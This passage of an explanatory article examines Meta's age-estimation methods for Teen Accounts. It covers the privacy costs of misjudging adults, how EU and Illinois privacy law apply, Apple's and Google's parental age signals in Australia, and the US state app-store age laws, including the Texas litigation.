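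In the earlier example, a universal ID check would involve all 95 million adults, whereas checking only the misplaced adults would involve at most 1.9 million, or 2%. This advantage shrinks if Meta restricts more adults in order to miss fewer teenagers, which the settlement allows. If 10% of adults were misplaced, the number would rise to 9.5 million.

Another reply is that Meta already has the data. This is largely true of likes and comments, but Meta would otherwise have no reason to request selfies and IDs. The age estimate can also reveal something the user has tried to hide. And even if the age check required no new data at first, it could make data collection harder to reduce later. For example, if a regulator told Meta to stop recording when people log in, the company could answer that it needed the information to protect children.

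The strongest reply is that teenagers in adult accounts lose privacy too. A 15-year-old with a public profile shows her photos to strangers, and many of them can message her. If Meta makes the profile private, she may gain more privacy from the age check than she loses. The argument is weaker for a 17-year-old, who can make her profile public again and whose old account may never become private.

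How far this reply justifies adults' loss of privacy depends on how much Teen Accounts reduce harm, and Meta has published too little to show that. For most adults, a background estimate probably intrudes so little that even a modest benefit to younger teenagers could justify it. It is much harder to justify demanding a passport from an adult because the software mistook them for a teenager.

### Does "not facial recognition" matter in law?

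Meta says its visual analysis is "not facial recognition", which helps it with some privacy laws, but the company must still follow European data protection law. The GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data probably don't apply if the software estimates that a photo shows a child without identifying the child.

The GDPR's ordinary rules still apply because Meta attaches the age estimate to an account. Meta needs a lawful basis for making the estimate, must tell users about it, and may use no more data than necessary. Users can ask Meta to correct inaccurate data about them. The GDPR also restricts decisions made by software alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Closing an account that a photographer relies on for customers could well count as significant, while turning on a reminder to take a break probably wouldn't.

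The EU's Digital Services Act, in its article on protecting minors, doesn't require platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor, which favours estimates from data Meta already has. The article also bans adverts based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. European teenagers whom Meta detects should therefore stop seeing such adverts, a privacy benefit that critics of age checks seldom mention.

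The United States has no general privacy law of this kind, but some states regulate biometric data. The Illinois law, known as BIPA, covers scans of face geometry and voiceprints. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against Meta over voice recordings, explains that before collecting this data, companies must give written notice of the purpose and duration of the collection and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation, or $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one.

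Meta has reason to take this law seriously. According to the complaint, the company paid $650 million over a Facebook feature that recognised faces in photos and suggested whom to tag, and $68.5 million over Instagram.

Whether the Illinois law covers visual analysis probably depends on whether the data could identify someone. Biometric Update's *Meta scores biometric privacy lawsuit win over Facebook non-users* reports that a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that "face signatures", the strings of numbers Facebook's tagging software made from photos, did not meet the law's definition of biometric identifiers. Meta could make the same argument about software that recognises only general signs of childhood.

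The Illinois voice-recording case shows how a court might reject that argument. One issue there, according to Dinzeo (2026), is whether Meta's account data could help identify users. Meta also knows which account posted a photo, so if its software stored measurements of a face, a plaintiff could argue that Meta was able to link them to a person, even if it never did. If Meta's July correction is accurate, its denial of using any biometric data would be a better defence than "not facial recognition".

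These laws matter less for the system Meta expanded in November. Meta has confirmed using visual analysis only to find under-13s, and a list of the accounts somebody follows isn't biometric data. In Illinois, Meta can therefore estimate a user's age from likes without the written release it might need for a face scan. In the EU, the GDPR covers both likes and face scans.

### How Apple's age signal works in Australia

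Meta argues that app stores should verify a young person's age once, when the family sets up a phone or downloads an app, so that dozens of apps don't each have to do it. Apple's signal, which Meta began using in Australia in November, is a voluntary version of this idea. Apple's *Age Range for Apps & Privacy*, from September 2025, describes how sharing works. For a 15-year-old in Brisbane, it could go like this:

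1. Her mother adds the girl's Apple account to a family group. The account already contains a birth date.
2. The mother turns on Age Range for Apps and confirms the age that follows from that date.
3. She chooses whether the phone should always share the age range, ask first, or never share it.
4. Instagram requests an age range and names the boundaries that it needs. In Australia, these might be 16 and 18.
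5. If sharing is allowed, the phone compares the birth date with those boundaries and replies that the user is under 16. It also indicates that a parent confirmed the age, and may say whether certain parental controls are on. It does not send the birth date.
6. Meta decides what to do with the answer. In this case, Australian law would require it to take reasonable steps to stop her from having an account.

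Apple's design limits the information each app receives, but Meta can still link the answer to everything else in the girl's Instagram account. The phone also keeps a record of which apps requested information and what they received. Apple encrypts this record so that the company itself can't read it.

The signal is accurate only if the birth date is. Teenagers who aren't in a family group can set up the feature themselves. If a 15-year-old gave Apple an adult birth date, the phone would identify her to Instagram as an adult, but would also indicate that she had confirmed her age herself. Meta could give self-confirmed ages less weight, but it hasn't said whether it does.

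Parents can also withhold the signal. If the mother in the example wants her daughter to stay on Instagram, she can choose never to share it. Instagram then learns only that the user has declined, as many adults will.

Google is introducing a similar signal on its Play store in Australia. According to eSafety, parents can choose to share an age range such as 16 to 17 through Google's Family Link app, without providing an ID or exact birth date. The regulator wants every platform covered by the under-16 law to accept both companies' signals, and says refusing would raise serious questions about a platform's commitment to finding underage users.

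Apple has separately begun checking that users in Australia, Brazil and Singapore are adults before they download apps rated 18+. Information Age's *Apple begins app store age checks in Australia* notes that Apple did not explain the "reasonable methods" it uses. Instagram is rated 16+ in Australia, so this check doesn't apply to it.

### Who should have to check?

Meta wants laws that require app stores to verify ages and get parents' consent. In its May post, Meta called this approach consistent and privacy-preserving, and said 88% of US parents support it. Parents who support the idea in a poll may feel differently about showing their own ID to download a game. Meta would also benefit, because Apple and Google would take on much of the work and some of the blame for mistakes.

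Apple and Google have the opposite interest, and both reject a general duty to verify every user. Apple argued in a 2025 paper on child safety that only a limited number of apps need to know a user's age, so a check at the store would make people hand over sensitive information unnecessarily. Google's Kate Charlet wrote in June 2025 that Meta's proposal would send detailed age data to millions of developers who don't need it, according to PPC Land's *Meta's AI can now spot underage users by their bone structure*. She added that it would miss people using desktop computers or preinstalled phone apps.

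Meta is right that one check can expose fewer documents than many, since a single check at the store would replace ten for somebody who uses ten apps that each demand an ID. But the store would also have to check people who use no such app. If people used fewer than one such app on average, checking everyone's ID at the store would mean more checks in total.

Behavioural estimates weaken Meta's argument further. If ten apps each misjudged a different 2% of adults, 20% of adults would have to prove their age, whereas a universal ID check would require proof from all of them. An app store could ask fewer adults for proof by inferring ages too, for example from how long someone has had an account, but it would make some of the same mistakes as Meta.

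The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* (2026) proposes that app developers remain legally responsible for protecting young users, because they decide what those users see. Operating systems would only have to supply privacy-preserving age signals to apps that request them. This would answer Charlet's objection about sending data to every developer, and it would prevent Meta from blaming Apple if a 15-year-old ends up in an adult account.

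EFF opposes even this kind of signal if the law requires it. EFF's *A.B. 1043's Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone* (2026) criticises a California law under which operating systems and app stores must sort users into age brackets. EFF expects developers to avoid the risk of liability by shutting minors out, even from apps that minors have a right to use. It also points out that many families, especially poorer ones, share devices, so a mother and son with one tablet could each get the signal meant for the other. Open-source developers may lack the staff to comply, and more companies would hold information about people's ages.

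### What US states require of app stores

Several states have already passed app-store age laws, but they differ in whether the store has to check the age it passes on.

| State | What the app store must do | Start | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Verify users' ages and get a parent's consent for minors' downloads and purchases | Originally 1 January 2026 | In force during an appeal |
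| Utah | Request users' ages and verify them | 6 May 2026 | Apple shares age categories for new accounts |
| Louisiana | Apply rules similar to those in Texas | 1 July 2026 | Apple shares age categories for new accounts |
| California | Ask the account holder for an age or birth date and pass on an age bracket | 2027 | Not yet in force |

Morrison Foerster's *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* explains that developers have duties under the Texas law too. The dates for Utah and Louisiana come from Biometric Update's *Apple updates Declared Age Range API for national, state-level age assurance laws*.

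Apple's system is less voluntary in places with such laws. According to PPC Land, the phone may use the law's age bands instead of the boundaries an app requests, and users may be unable to decline. The Texas bands are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and adult, which fit the settlement's age groups well. They would be less useful in a country like Greece, where the new minimum age of 15 falls inside the 13-to-15 band.

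California's law requires much less proof. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* explains that the account holder only has to "indicate" an age, so a teenager who controls the account can lie to Apple just as she lied to Instagram, and every app that requests her age will receive the same false one. Biometric Update's *App store age brackets power California age assurance law* adds that the law shields Apple and Google from much of the liability for wrong age signals, but treats apps as knowing a user's age once they receive a signal.

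A trial judge blocked the Texas law on free-speech grounds after applying strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for such a law. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, then let it take effect, at first without giving reasons. Goldman, a law professor who opposes all legal mandates for online age checks, criticised that step in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things* because opponents can hardly appeal a decision that the court hasn't explained.

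On 4 June 2026, the appeals court said Texas was likely to win and kept the law in force during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says* (2026). A coalition of advocates and think tanks then asked the Supreme Court to intervene, arguing that Texas had tried to "age-gate internet use", as MediaPost's *SCOTUS Urged To Block 'Unprecedented' Restrictions On Apps* (2026) reports. The Supreme Court declined on 6 July, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026). This left the law in force, but the Court did not decide whether it is constitutional.

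The appeals court has since heard the case. *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks* (Sellers, 2026) reported in August that the outcome could depend on how the law defines app stores. No ruling had appeared by early December.

Texas won its case about pornography sites, but that law covered sites with a large amount of material that states may keep from minors. The app-store law reaches much further, because app stores also distribute news, games and Bible apps, which minors have a right to use. The law has a good chance of surviving if the courts treat an app store like an adult bookshop, and a weaker one if they treat it like an ordinary bookshop that checks everyone's age at the door.

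### How the four methods compare

EFF's *Age Assurance Methods Explained* concludes that no available method is entirely private, fully accurate and usable by everyone. But the methods have different weaknesses, so a platform can reduce the harm by choosing which to use first and what to offer people when that method fails.

| Method | Who holds the data | Who may be left out | How it commonly fails |
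|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from behaviour | Meta | People who rarely post or like anything | Misjudges people near 18 |
| Government ID | Meta for 30 days; Yoti during the check | People without an accepted ID | A thief steals the copies, or a teenager borrows an ID |
| Selfie | Instagram and Yoti during the check | People in countries where Instagram doesn't offer it | Misjudges young adults, or someone else takes the selfie |
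| Device signal | Apple or Google has the birth date; Meta gets a range | Desktop users and people who share a device | The birth date is false, or nobody has turned on sharing |

Who is legally responsible for checking ages depends more on which law applies than on which method is used. Under the US settlement and Australia's under-16 law, Meta remains responsible whichever method it uses. Texas law divides the duty between app stores and developers, while California law leaves apps with most of the risk if an age signal is wrong. The US settlement requires Meta to consider age signals from Apple and Google, but doesn't let it rely on them alone to assess all its users.

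A parent-confirmed signal is the least intrusive of the four for a family that chooses to use it. It would be a sensible first source for Meta, and it could save a 16-year-old in Australia from sending in a passport. But it can't identify the teenagers Meta's AI is looking for if they also gave Apple a false birth date. A verified signal could identify more of them, but far more adults would have to prove their age than Meta requires now.

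Meta also proposes sending its age estimates back to the app stores, so they can correct a wrong age across all the apps a teenager uses. This could catch a 15-year-old who lied to both Meta and the app store. But if Instagram mistook the 34-year-old teacher for a teenager, the app store could pass that mistake on to apps that had never analysed her posts. Meta hasn't explained whether she would have to appeal to Instagram, to the app store, or to each app.
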